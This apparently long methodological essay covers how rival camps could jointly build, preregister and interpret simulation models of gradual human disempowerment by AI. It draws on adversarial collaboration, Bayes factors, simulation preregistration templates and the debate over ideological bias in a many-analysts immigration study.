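p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) × p(θ | M) dθ

This is the probability that the model gave to the data, averaged over all values of θ and weighted by the prior. With two rival models, Bayes' rule then gives

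P(M₁ | y) / P(M₂ | y) = [p(y | M₁) / p(y | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

The term in the first brackets on the right, the Bayes factor, is the same for every reader who accepts the two models. The last term is how strongly a reader favoured one model over the other before the study. Two readers can therefore agree on how much a study should change their views and still disagree afterwards about how likely each model is.

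INTREPID, a consortium that is testing three theories of consciousness, plans to use this approach. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its experiments, in which an object fades from a person's awareness while still on the screen. Participants either move their eyes to the object or keep their eyes still while the picture moves, so that the eye receives the same image either way. Active inference holds that what we see changes only when we actively sample the world, so its supporters predict with high confidence that the object will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. Supporters of integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by a system's causal structure, predict with low confidence either the same result or no difference.

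Suppose, for illustration, that the two sides turned these predictions into the following probabilities.

| Result | Active inference | Integrated information theory | Bayes factor for active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sooner | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |
| No difference | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1/9 |
| Later | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1/2 |

Active inference makes the riskier prediction. Its odds double if the object reappears sooner, but fall to a ninth of their previous value if there is no difference. The factors from independent experiments multiply. If two experiments like this one found that the object reappeared sooner and a third found no difference, the combined factor would be 2 × 2 × 1/9, or 4/9, which slightly favours integrated information theory. Researchers usually work with logarithms so that they can add the results instead.

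The table also illustrates what Chis-Ciure calls the "No-Free-Confirmation Lemma". Each side's probabilities add up to one, so a side that gives one result more probability than its rival does must give some other result less. In the table, the differences between the two sides are +0.45, −0.40 and −0.05, which add up to zero. If both sides state their probabilities before the experiment, a theory that could gain from it could also lose.

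Theories stated in words often do not supply those probabilities, so someone has to. Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) describe another INTREPID experiment in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*. It tests whether distances look shorter when they span the eye's blind spot. They note that the theories predicted the direction of any effect but not its size. One side expected space to seem smaller there but did not say how much smaller would matter. Proponents and sceptics of AI risk would have the same difficulty if they agreed that human influence might fall but never said how far.

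### When nobody can observe the outcome

A more serious obstacle to using this mathematics on disempowerment is that the model evidence depends on the data y, and no such data exist. Simulation output cannot replace y, because a proponent's model will tend to produce the world that proponents expect.

In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) present a system that uses language models to represent rival theories, writes candidate models as programs and chooses experiments that should tell them apart. In a simulated test with three theories of how people sort things into categories, the system recovered the true theory, though less reliably in the hardest settings. The researchers could check this because they knew which theory was true in the simulation, but no one knows which theory of disempowerment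 is true.

Modellers can instead apply the mathematics at individual forks where evidence exists, such as how often officials overrule an AI's advice. They can also test the reasoning, as McQueen and Müller (2026) propose in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, a template for disputes that experiments cannot readily settle.

In their procedure, an advocate and a critic first identify the weak points of a theory and agree on what sort of argument would shift their views. The critic then writes the strongest version of the theory, under the advocate's supervision, and practises defending it. After that, the critic develops objections, and the advocate checks them for misunderstandings and tries to answer them with the theory's existing ideas. They repeat these last steps until the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument answers an objection, or the advocate concedes that the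 theory needs revising. If every answer was already obvious from the literature, the collaboration has not yet succeeded.

A sceptic could work through Sahoo's model in this way. If the sceptic objected that institutions can rebuild lost capacity, the advocate would have to revise the model or find a better argument that they will not rebuild it. Either would be progress without needing data from the future. But the template covers one theory at a time and has no rules for interpreting a large set of results. A joint model space needs both the critic's careful reconstruction of the other side's view and the advance commitments of the experimental projects.

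### A protocol for a joint model space

The following protocol combines steps from these projects. No one appears to have run it on AI disempowerment.

1. **Choose the camps and an arbiter.** Each camp says which view it represents, since sceptics doubt the risk for different reasons. Mellers and colleagues recommend a trusted colleague as arbiter when theoretical differences are deep. Each camp then writes the strongest case for the other side, and the other side corrects it.

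2. **Agree on the outcome measure.** The camps define human influence, the level below which its loss counts as disempowerment and how long the loss must last. They use numbers, so that nobody can decide later that a fall was too small to matter.

3. **Let each camp nominate forks.** Proponents might nominate competition between firms, and sceptics might nominate regulation or public resistance. Neither camp needs the other's permission to put a fork on the list.

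4. **Admit any option that one camp can defend in writing.** The defence gives a reason for thinking the option possible and goes into the public record. A veto would let a camp remove the options that threaten its conclusion. The price is a larger model space.

5. **Register weights and predicted results.** Each camp gives a probability to every option and says which forks it considers linked. It also predicts how many cells will end in disempowerment and which fork will matter most. INTREPID asked the leaders of each theory for predictions and confidence levels even for experiments designed around a rival theory. In a model space, predictions would also show readers whether a camp knew which way its own nominations would push the result.

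6. **Freeze the code.** Both camps check that the program represents each option as its sponsor intended, and the arbiter deposits a dated copy in a public registry. Abbatecola and colleagues published simulated data showing what each theory expected, which is a good way to find misunderstandings early. The camps can test small parts of the program on invented settings, but nobody runs the full space yet.

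7. **Fix the decision rules.** For every possible pattern of results, the camps write down what it counts for, what it counts against and what each of them will then change. Chis-Ciure recommends a residual category for failed or inconclusive results, so that every result has an agreed reading. If the simulation involves chance, the rules also state how many runs a cell needs before its verdict counts.

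8. **Let a neutral party run the models.** Someone outside both camps runs every cell. INTREPID's laboratories agreed on general principles but planned to write and run their analyses separately, under a committee's oversight, so that one laboratory's habits would not bias the results. Two programmers could likewise code the same equations independently and compare the output.

9. **Log every deviation.** Plans change when programs fail or an equation turns out to be ambiguous. INTREPID requires its laboratories and the leaders of the three theories to agree on each amendment, and records the change and the reason for it with a date.

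10. **Publish jointly, with dissent.** All participants sign the report of the results, and camps that still disagree write separate discussions of a length set beforehand. Under the protocol of Mellers and colleagues, the arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. They also insist on deadlines, because delay is likely to breed discord.

Mellers and colleagues advise participants to assume the first study will be inconclusive and to let each side propose one more, since people often have good ideas after seeing a result they dislike. In a joint model space, each camp could add one fork after the first run. The report would label these forks as added after the original commitment.

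### A decision rule for the eight models

The small example with firms, a legal floor and a regulator shows what a decision rule does. Suppose that the camps count a cell as disempowerment if human influence H ends below 0.35, and call a result robust only if at least seven of the eight cells agree. They might sign these rules:

| Cells that end in disempowerment | Reading | What the camps have agreed to do |
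|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | Disempowerment is robust in this space | Sceptics stop saying that it depends on one doubtful assumption |
| 0 or 1 | Its absence is robust in this space | Proponents stop saying that competition alone is enough to cause it |
| 2 to 6 | Not robust | Neither camp claims support, and both study the fork that changes the most verdicts |

Three cells end in disempowerment and five do not, so the result is not robust. Neither a proponent citing the three nor a sceptic citing the five can claim that the result confirms their view.

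To find the fork that matters most, the arbiter compares pairs of cells that differ at only one fork. Each fork has four such pairs. Adding the regulator's cap changes the verdict in three of them. The exception is the pair in which the advantage of delegating runs out and the law guarantees a floor, because H stays above 0.35 there even without a cap. Adding the floor changes the verdict in only one pair, where the advantage runs out and there is no cap. Changing the advantage also changes it in only one pair, where there is a floor and no cap. Under the third rule, both camps therefore study correction next.

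At the stricter threshold of 0.2, where only one cell counts, the proponents would have to make the concession in the second row. Each fork would then change the verdict in exactly one pair, so no fork would stand out for further study. Requiring seven cells is also a convention, and if five were enough, the absence of disempowerment would be robust even at the 0.35 threshold. Signing the rules first stops the camps from choosing these numbers to suit the result only if they can't easily predict the result. Real camps would therefore need a less transparent model than this one.

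The Bayesian mathematics would apply again if the two camps studied correction, because regulators' actions leave evidence. Suppose a government caps the share of decisions that firms in one industry may delegate to AI. Both camps agree beforehand that the cap has a 70% chance of holding for five years if regulators can generally correct course, and a 30% chance if they cannot. The proponent starts out 80% confident that correction fails, and the sceptic 20%.

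| Evidence | Proponent's probability of disempowerment | Sceptic's probability of disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.768 | 0.072 |
| The cap holds | 0.606 | 0.035 |
| The cap fails | 0.867 | 0.133 |

Both camps move in the same direction, but neither comes close to the other's view. Evidence could still add up. If three such caps held independently, the proponent's probability would fall to about 0.23. The camps would then have learned something about disempowerment without waiting for it to happen, but only if a cap in one industry is informative about regulators in general. They would have to argue about that before the first cap took effect.

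### What it adds to registering alone, and what it costs

A modeller who registers a plan alone already gets some of these benefits, because readers can see any later change. But a proponent who never thought of regulators could register the four cells uncorrected and follow the plan faithfully. A sceptic involved in the planning would have added the cap.

The sceptic's signature also matters because an outsider who dislikes a registered result can say that the outcome measure was wrong or that the model left out something obvious. A sceptic who approved the measure and nominated forks has given up most of those objections, and so has the proponent. Modellers could get part of the benefit with less effort by asking an opponent to comment on a plan before registering it. The opponent might notice the missing regulator, but would not be committed to any reading of the results.

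Joint commitment is slow. Most of the scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed found it harder than their usual projects, often because they had to discuss definitions and methods at length. INTREPID's theorists selected their experiments at workshops in late 2020, and data collection was still under way according to the protocol that Abbatecola and colleagues published in January 2026. A simulation needs no human participants and should take less time to run, but the negotiations could take just as long.

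The method also handles only a few views at once. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) objects that such projects take years and cost a great deal, while the field has more than two dozen theories. Views on AI disempowerment do not fall into two camps either. An economist who expects markets to protect people and an engineer who expects AI progress to stall are both sceptics, but they would nominate different forks. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be of little use to people whose theories were not included.

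They also warn that researchers looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can compromise by testing something peripheral. Modellers of disempowerment might include a cap on delegation, which is easy to code, and leave out whether officials who keep their formal authority still have any real influence. Letting either camp nominate a fork without the other's consent reduces that risk, but someone still has to turn the harder question into an equation that both camps recognise.

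## Whether a model should be registered before it is run

A modeller who cannot find a willing sceptic, or cannot wait years for a joint project, can still register a plan alone. Supporters think this provides much of the benefit of joint commitment with less effort. Opponents think nobody should commit to a model's design before building it. People have mostly argued about this in statistics, psychology and ecology, and only some of their arguments apply to models of disempowerment.

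### What a plan for a simulation contains

In statistics, a simulation study tests a statistical method on artificial data with known properties to see whether the method recovers the truth. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 articles that reported such studies. It found that 77% gave no measure of the uncertainty in their results, 64% did not share their code, and only 8% explained why they chose the number of repetitions they used.

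Siepe and colleagues responded with a form for registering simulations, the *ADEMP-PreReg Template for Simulation Studies* (2024). It follows ADEMP, a framework that Tim Morris and colleagues introduced in 2019. The letters stand for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities that an analysis tries to estimate), methods and performance measures. The template illustrates every item with a comparison of three ways to analyse an experiment that measures people before and after a treatment. The last column of this table suggests what a disempowerment modeller could write instead.

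| Item | Example in the template | Disempowerment model |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Compare three methods of analysis | Find out whether a cap on delegation preserves human influence |
| Data-generating mechanism | Two groups of 50 people, three effect sizes and three correlations, giving nine conditions | The equations, the forks and the options at each fork |
| Estimand | The effect of the treatment, which the researchers set themselves | Human influence at the end of a run, which has no known true value |
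| Methods | Three regressions | No direct counterpart, but could list policies to compare |
| Performance measures | Rate of false positives, power to detect an effect, bias | Share of runs or cells that end in disempowerment |

The part of the template on the data-generating mechanism applies best to risk models. In it, researchers state which factors they will vary, which values they will use and why, and how they will combine the factors. A modeller who plans to run every combination registers a whole model space. Varying one factor at a time would show nothing about how the factors interact.

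Performance measures carry over less well. Statisticians can calculate a method's bias, the average gap between its estimates and the true value, because they chose the true value. Nobody knows the true future level of human influence, so a modeller can only register what to measure and how to interpret it, including the level that counts as disempowerment. The template makes the item on interpretation optional. It should be compulsory for disempowerment, since moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.35 raised the number of bad endings in the eight-model example from one to three.

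If a model involves chance, the template's method for choosing the number of runs carries over unchanged. Suppose that a share p of all possible runs of a cell would end in disempowerment. An estimate of p from n runs has a standard error, or typical size of error due to chance, of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is largest when p is one half. It is then five percentage points with 100 runs, one point with 2,500 runs, and half a point with 10,000 runs, the number in the template's example.

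Modellers also use the template to state how they will handle runs that fail. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research* (Pawel and Siepe, 2025) describes a review of 482 simulation studies, only 23% of which mentioned such failures. Failed runs could easily distort the results of a disempowerment model. If the program tends to crash when delegation gets close to 100%, a modeller who discards crashed runs will discard many of the worst outcomes.

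A modeller working alone should probably also state how neutral they are. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) includes a statement of the researchers' neutrality about the methods they compare in its suggested protocol for studies of statistical methods. A disempowerment modeller could state how likely they thought disempowerment was before they started. This would not make the model neutral, but readers would know which direction of bias to expect.

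Planning can also improve a model directly. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Why I like preregistration and it's not about p-hacking* (2025), recommends a kind of preregistration in which researchers simulate data before collecting real data, which requires them to write down a full model of the process they are studying. Disempowerment modellers cannot separate the simulation from the study in this way, because the simulated data are their results.

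### Registering a model in stages

Modellers often object that they cannot fill in a preregistration form because each decision depends on how the previous one turned out. Gould, Jones and colleagues, in *But I can't preregister my research*, offer ecologists a method called adaptive preregistration. The modeller registers an interim plan at each stage, and each plan can include rules for choices that depend on results not yet available. A rule must state what the modeller needs to find out, which analysis and data will answer it, and what they will choose for each possible answer. Version-control software keeps every draft, so a reader can see what changed and when.

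The modellers tried the method on a study of rivers in Victoria, Australia, where managers release water from dams partly to keep riverbank plants healthy. They wanted to know how these releases affected the number of plant species and the area the plants covered.

The modellers registered three main versions. The first described the most complex model they hoped to use for each outcome. They doubted that the patchy data could support such models, so the second version set out a pilot analysis of a single site with good records over time. In the third, they used what they had learned to plan the analysis of all the sites, and included a decision tree for when to fall back on simpler models. This version also specified that they would start with a statistical distribution suited to counts with many zeros and consider another if the counts varied more than it allowed.

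The plan probably constrained the team. The project lead thought they would otherwise have tried more variations on the structure and variables. The lead modeller suspected that having no plan might have produced models that fitted the data better but had weaker links to the study's aims. The team also recorded early decisions that would normally have gone unreported.

But the work took much longer than planned. The project lead had expected a delay of about a month, and attributed the extra time to the team's inexperience with preregistration, improvements to the template during the project and the complexity of the analysis. The plan also had gaps. One rule did not state that it applied only to certain models, and the team did not register which combinations of terms it would try, or in what order. When Gould later compared the analysis with the plan, some of the rules were hard to find.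 The evidence comes from only one project. The people who designed the method evaluated it themselves, and had no similar project done the usual way for comparison.

Disempowerment modellers could adopt the decision tree. A modeller might register a plan to replace a straight-line equation with one that levels off at zero if any test run produces a negative value for human influence, which would be meaningless. Technical faults should trigger such changes, not unwelcome results. A rule that strengthened the forgetting term whenever fewer than half the runs ended in collapse would bias the model towards collapse, even if the rule were registered in advance.

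The river team's pilot is harder for a disempowerment modeller to copy. The team tried out its ideas on one site and then applied them to many others, although the final analysis also included the pilot site. A modeller who tests a few cells before registering the rest may already know most of their results, because the same equations produce every cell.

### The case for leaving models open

Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist known for mathematical models of memory, argued against general use of preregistration at a 2018 meeting of the Psychonomic Society. According to the abstract of his talk, which appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art*, most scientific progress comes from unexpected results, and much of it comes from causal accounts that explain broad patterns across many conditions. A scientist building such an account has no single prediction to register at the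 start.

MacEachern and Van Zandt (2019), in *Preregistration of Modeling Exercises May Not Be Useful*, expect preregistration of model development to make data exploration rarer and less creative, and they worry about its long-term effect on future generations of cognitive scientists. They consider "under-modeling" as big a problem as overfitting, which is the usual concern of critics of flexible modelling. An overfitted model matches random noise and then fails on new data. Under-modeling happens when researchers apply a standard technique without exploring the data and miss what is in them. Instead of preregistration, MacEachern and Van Zandt would require researchers to publish their raw data and code.

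Aba Szollosi and colleagues question whether registration addresses the right problem. According to Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), they think a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on whether researchers used statistical tests correctly. If a theory is vague enough to fit any outcome, a registered test of it shows very little. This objection is serious for models of disempowerment because the general thesis that humans may gradually lose influence is compatible with many different equations, and registering one set of them does not make the thesis more precise.

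Registration might make a modeller less open-minded. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that people can become more committed to a procedure after registering it, and may then dismiss good criticism or avoid switching to a better test without realising why.

In the eight-model example, modellers could find a better plan for counting futures only by building the model and working out the endings. The regulator's cap makes some of the eight cells duplicates, so someone who registered a count of the cells beforehand would have committed to counting two futures twice.

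### Replies and a middle position

Wagenmakers and colleagues answered Shiffrin on the Bayesian Spectacles blog. They stress that researchers may depart from a registered plan as long as they report it, and that Wagenmakers's own registered papers often contain a section on such deviations. They accept that preregistration is less useful when people know little about a phenomenon and are building a first model of it, but they think modellers underestimate their own biases.

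Bayesian Spectacles gives the example of Dr. deVille, an imaginary researcher who has invented a model of memory. The model explains three phenomena well and two others badly, which raises the question of whether her next paper will mention all five. She also finds that the model fails for people who own dogs, adjusts it, and reports that it predicts an effect only in people without dogs. Readers cannot tell that she made the adjustment after seeing the data. According to Bayesian Spectacles, she was free to explore in this way, but the usual statistics no longer mean what they appear to mean, so she needs to test the adjusted model on new people.

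Blinding can allow some exploration while limiting bias. In one project, Wagenmakers and others shuffled the most important variable in a dataset before giving it to a modeller. The modeller could choose a suitable model but could not steer the choice towards a preferred result.

MacEachern and Van Zandt cited one project as an example of creative, unpredictable modelling. Three analysts each built a model of a small dataset as creatively as they liked, then gave a detailed description of the model and their strategy to a neutral party, who tested the models on a larger dataset. In *Robust Diversity in Cognitive Science* (2019), Vandekerckhove, White and colleagues use the same project to argue against MacEachern and Van Zandt. They consider it an excellent example of registration, because the analysts committed to their models before the final test.

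Thomas Palmeri took a middle position in the same debate. He described how a model of how people learn categories made a clear prediction that failed, which led researchers to explore a different model that later held up well. He objected to calling such work "merely exploratory". He and others also asked how much detail modellers should give in a postregistration, a record written afterwards of the paths they tried. A disempowerment modeller could keep such a record without deciding anything in advance, though readers would have to trust that it was complete.

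These replies rely on testing the finished model on fresh data, which disempowerment modellers do not have. If Dr. deVille studied disempowerment, she could adjust her model until it ended in collapse, and there would be no data from new participants to show that she was wrong. Registration would still tell readers which options she had planned to try, but it could not replace a test on fresh data.

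Publishing the code, as MacEachern and Van Zandt recommend, is enough for some models. Readers can see from Sahoo's equation for institutional capacity that capacity never grows, so a registered plan would add very little. When there are thousands of cells, readers need more than the code. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that shared code lets others repeat the final analysis but does not reveal which versions the researchers tried and abandoned. Readers can compare a registered list of options with the published ones.

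### Secret runs

A modeller can more easily see a result before registering the plan for it than a psychologist can, because a simulation can be run in a few hours, while an experiment usually requires recruiting participants.

John Horton and colleagues have questioned the point of registering experiments that take seconds and cost about a dollar, such as those that use language models as stand-ins for human participants. Vaccaro replies that these experiments need registration more, because researchers can quickly and cheaply try many versions until one gives the answer they want. Vaccaro illustrated this by running 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to be influenced by a number they have just seen. The versions differed in choices such as the language model, the wording and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none,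 and some showed the reverse effect.

The ADEMP-PreReg template suggests ways to make a registration date more credible. Researchers can use real data that they open only after registering, or run the simulation on a shared server that records the time. They can also take the random seed from a future event, such as next Saturday's lottery draw. The seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random numbers, and the same program with the same seed gives the same result. Since the seed isn't known until the draw, nobody can carry out that exact run earlier.

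Choosing the seed by lottery protects against a modeller who tries many seeds and reports the most convenient one. Suppose half of all possible runs of a cell end in disempowerment, and a modeller who reports 20 runs wants at least 14 of them to end that way. A single seed has about a 6% chance of producing that result, but a modeller who tries 20 seeds has about a 70% chance of finding one that does.

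The lottery does not stop the modeller from running the same program with other seeds before registering. If the number of runs is large, every seed gives nearly the same answer, as it should in a well-designed simulation, so the modeller can learn the result almost perfectly in advance. The lottery also does not help with a model that has no randomness, like Sahoo's. A time stamp from a shared server has a similar weakness, because the modeller might have already run the model on a laptop.

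Vaccaro instead proposes that researchers disclose on a form how many versions they tried beforehand and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. Someone who tested 15 wordings before choosing one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know about the other 14. Researchers can lie about this, though Vaccaro argues that a public record makes lying riskier. For disempowerment models, this disclosure would probably be more useful than a lottery seed, since most modellers will have run some version of their program before they know enough to write a plan.

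### Early and late models

In *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of established methods tend to gain more from registration than first studies of new ones. They think registration mainly helps readers judge whether the results support the conclusions, by letting them see which conditions the researchers considered and why.

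Georg Heinze and colleagues divide research on statistical methods into four phases, which Pawel and Siepe summarise. In phase I, researchers introduce an idea and show that it is valid in theory, often with simple examples. In phase II, they try it on real data in a limited way. In phase III, they compare it with competing methods in a wide range of realistic settings, and in phase IV, they review the accumulated evidence and look for pitfalls.

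Most disempowerment models appear to be in phase I. Moon and Boudreaux introduce an algebra of coalitions to describe the loss of human agency, and Sahoo uses an equation to show that one set of assumptions leads to permanent decline. Park and colleagues moved partly into phase II when they fitted their model to international test scores, but the scores could not establish the threshold at which capability collapses. Nobody appears to have compared these models with each other as phase III requires.

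Usually, only the people who built a disempowerment model have evaluated it. This is normal in statistics too. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles that evaluated statistical methods and found that 92% covered at least one method introduced in the same article. Only one article explicitly stated its hypotheses.

They argue that such first evaluations are almost always exploratory, even when they look like tests. Researchers rarely know enough about a new method to plan a proper test of it. They usually prefer their own method and know it better than its rivals, and they may have developed and evaluated it on the same examples. This last problem is especially hard to avoid with disempowerment, because a modeller often has a particular kind of collapse in mind from the start and adjusts the equations until they produce it. Running the finished model then shows that the adjustment worked,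 which is useful but doesn't test the model.

A modeller with a new equation therefore has little to gain from a detailed registered plan. Calling the work exploratory and keeping a record of what was tried would usually be enough. Siepe and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that requiring registration even for early exploratory studies could slow research.

A modeller who uses an early model to give advice or justify a law should meet a higher standard than one who is exploring an idea. Siepe and colleagues mention a popular rule that researchers should have at least ten events, such as deaths or recoveries, for each variable in a certain kind of analysis. The rule has been cited more than 8,000 times, but later researchers could not replicate the simulation behind it. Moon and Boudreaux published policy recommendations with their model, including a minimum human presence in some decisions.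 Those recommendations may be sensible for reasons other than the model.

A joint model space would be closer to phase III, because it would compare equations and options that already exist. Proponents and sceptics would know roughly what the main modelling choices were and could register them without guessing. The template's developers likewise told the Center for Open Science in an interview that they expect registration to help most once researchers understand the relevant mechanisms, the competing methods and the standards for judging them. Disempowerment researchers have candidate mechanisms and methods but have not agreed on the standards.

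### Whether registration changes results

Some of the best-known evidence on registration comes from clinical trials. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become a requirement, only 2 did. Maziarz takes this as evidence that registries somewhat reduced publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published while others are not. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other features of medical trials changed over the same decades.

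In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports, for which journals had reviewed the study plans in advance, with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Part of the gap may be because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, including earlier findings they want to check.

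Ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, has a weaker record. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They found that the preregistered studies typically had larger samples but did not have fewer positive results or smaller effect sizes.

Evidence from economics suggests that the detail of a plan matters. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until a result passes the usual threshold for significance. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies with a full preanalysis plan, which sets out the statistical analysis in advance, showed less p-hacking. Researchers chose whether to write such plans, so those who did may have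 been more careful anyway.

Many plans are not that detailed. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, discusses a study in which coders rated psychology preregistrations and found that many contained too little information, with no significant improvement over time. Maziarz cites other work in which about half of preregistered psychology studies did not report every hypothesis they had planned to test. In a Dutch clinical trial, observers noticed that researchers made some decisions without realising there were alternatives, so the researchers could not have registered those decisions.

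None of these comparisons involved simulations. Siepe and colleagues and Lange and colleagues reviewed simulation studies and found that they are often poorly reported and rarely state hypotheses, but neither review compared registered simulations with unregistered ones. Pawel and colleagues rigged a simulation to make a useless method look good. This shows that a modeller's choices can produce a misleading result, but it doesn't show that registration would have prevented it. The case for registering disempowerment models therefore rests on an analogy with experiments.

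Registering a disempowerment model is only partly like registering a study in medicine or psychology. Much of the benefit in those fields may come from making negative results public. Registration could help in the same way if modellers tend not to publish models that end well, because a journal could accept a plan before anyone runs the model. But registration also limits p-hacking by making researchers choose their analysis before they see the data, and a disempowerment modeller may be able to work out the ending from the equations before registering anything.

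### Registering a design because of its result

Maziarz thinks that preregistration would leave a problem no single team can solve, even if the plan were perfect and followed exactly. Researchers gain more from publishing new findings than from confirming old ones, and their results depend on small choices of design and analysis, many of which are equally defensible. A team can therefore do what Maziarz calls "pre-hacking", which is to register a design that it expects to contradict the existing literature, follow it honestly and publish a surprising result.

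One of Maziarz's examples comes from drug trials. Researchers often compare a drug with a sugar pill, but they can instead use an active placebo, which imitates the drug's side effects. Participants given an active placebo may be more likely to think they are receiving the drug, and so to report feeling better. A researcher who wants the drug to look effective can therefore choose the sugar pill and register that choice in advance without breaking any rule.

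If many teams do this, the literature will contain many careful, registered studies with conflicting results. Maziarz argues that a public registry would not prevent readers from drawing false conclusions, because they still would not know which competing design to believe.

Disempowerment models make pre-hacking easier because a modeller can calculate how each of the eight example models ends before choosing one to register, whereas someone choosing a placebo can only guess how much it will affect the result. A proponent could register the model with no floor and no regulator, where human influence falls to zero, and a sceptic could register the one with both, where it stays at 0.65. If gloomy models had dominated the journals for a few years, an ambitious modeller with no strong view would have a reason to register the sceptic's choice.

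Maziarz suggests multiverse methods as one possible remedy, and Vaccaro recommends registering the multiverse, with all its options and a rule for combining the results. Modellers who registered all eight cells could not publish only the most surprising one. They could still choose forks for the novelty of the likely results, and a modeller working alone has nobody to object to that choice.

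## Whether modellers' prior views shape their models

Committing to a model in advance, alone or with an opponent, is worth the effort only if modellers' hopes and expectations affect what they build. Nobody appears to have tested this on models of disempowerment. The most direct test comes from survey research on immigration, where dozens of teams stated their views before analysing the same data.

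### Seventy-one teams with the same data

In 2018, Nate Breznau and two colleagues invited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Each team reproduced a published study that had found no effect in 17 European countries, then extended it as it thought best. In all, 158 researchers in 71 teams submitted 1,253 statistical models. The organisers converted every result into the change in support for social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. In a tenth of the models, support fell by at least 7.1 percentage points, and in another tenth it rose by at least 5.2 points.

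Before analysing the data, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The project's first report, in 2022, concluded that differences between researchers did not explain the spread of results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the same data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and concluded that researchers' politics did matter. They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. After adjusting for the teams' size, disciplines, skills and experience, they found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 8.5 percentage points higher than those of anti-immigration teams.

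The two reports differ over whether to hold the teams' methods constant. Suppose every pro-immigration team chose a method that gives +3 and every anti-immigration team chose one that gives −3. Anyone who compared only teams with the same method would find no effect of politics, even though politics determined every result. Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 report made this mistake. Breznau, who worked on both reports, at first doubted the association between politics and results, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*.

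Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey's questions about different programmes into one measure of support
- whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net migration per year)
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year have things in common
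- whether to include every country in the survey
- whether to include the 2016 round of the survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these options. No single choice mattered much, but some combinations tended to give high estimates and others low ones. Borjas and Breznau calculated an expected result for each combination by averaging the results of all the models that used it. The expected results of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 5.8 points, 68% of the 8.5-point gap. When Borjas and Breznau measured each team's politics by the share of its members on either side, the figure was 54%.

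This calculation is partly circular. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest results, so the expected result of those combinations is just the average of what those teams reported. If the teams had obtained low estimates for some other reason, such as a decision outside the five, the calculation would still have attributed them to the five choices.

The teams had also registered their planned models, though many left out details. Other participants rated the designs without seeing the results, and gave the moderate teams the highest average score. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the raters may have preferred conventional designs, which do not necessarily produce more accurate results.

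### The reanalysis and the reply

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published figures but rejected the conclusion. They argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 results from four teams, and that those results contradict the ideology hypothesis. Once they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they calculated and weighted the results as in the 2022 report.

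The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains how the four teams dropped out of the comparison between pro- and anti-immigration researchers. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for academic discipline by giving each category of team its own baseline. If a category contains only one team, its baseline is that team's own average, so the team cannot affect the comparison.

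The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams depends heavily on whether the analysis adjusts for discipline. Without any adjustment, the gap is about 5 points and not statistically significant, according to a table in Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). Adjusting for discipline alone raises it to 10 points and makes it significant. Borjas and Breznau defend the adjustment because disciplines teach different methods and may also differ in their politics. Auspurg and Brüderl object that this does not explain why discipline should have hidden the effect of politics.

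The original authors, Borjas and Breznau, replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). They call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to correct their conclusions, whose limits they say they had already acknowledged. In the reply's preprint, they add that their critics have checked more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, which they take as a sign that the critics may be biased too.

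Each side also ran its own multiverse analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a significant effect of ideology (p < 0.10) in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant positive effect in only three, the original authors' preferred model and two close variants. Either analysis alone would probably look conclusive. The two sides disagreed about which modelling options to include, and neither had agreed to the other's list beforehand.

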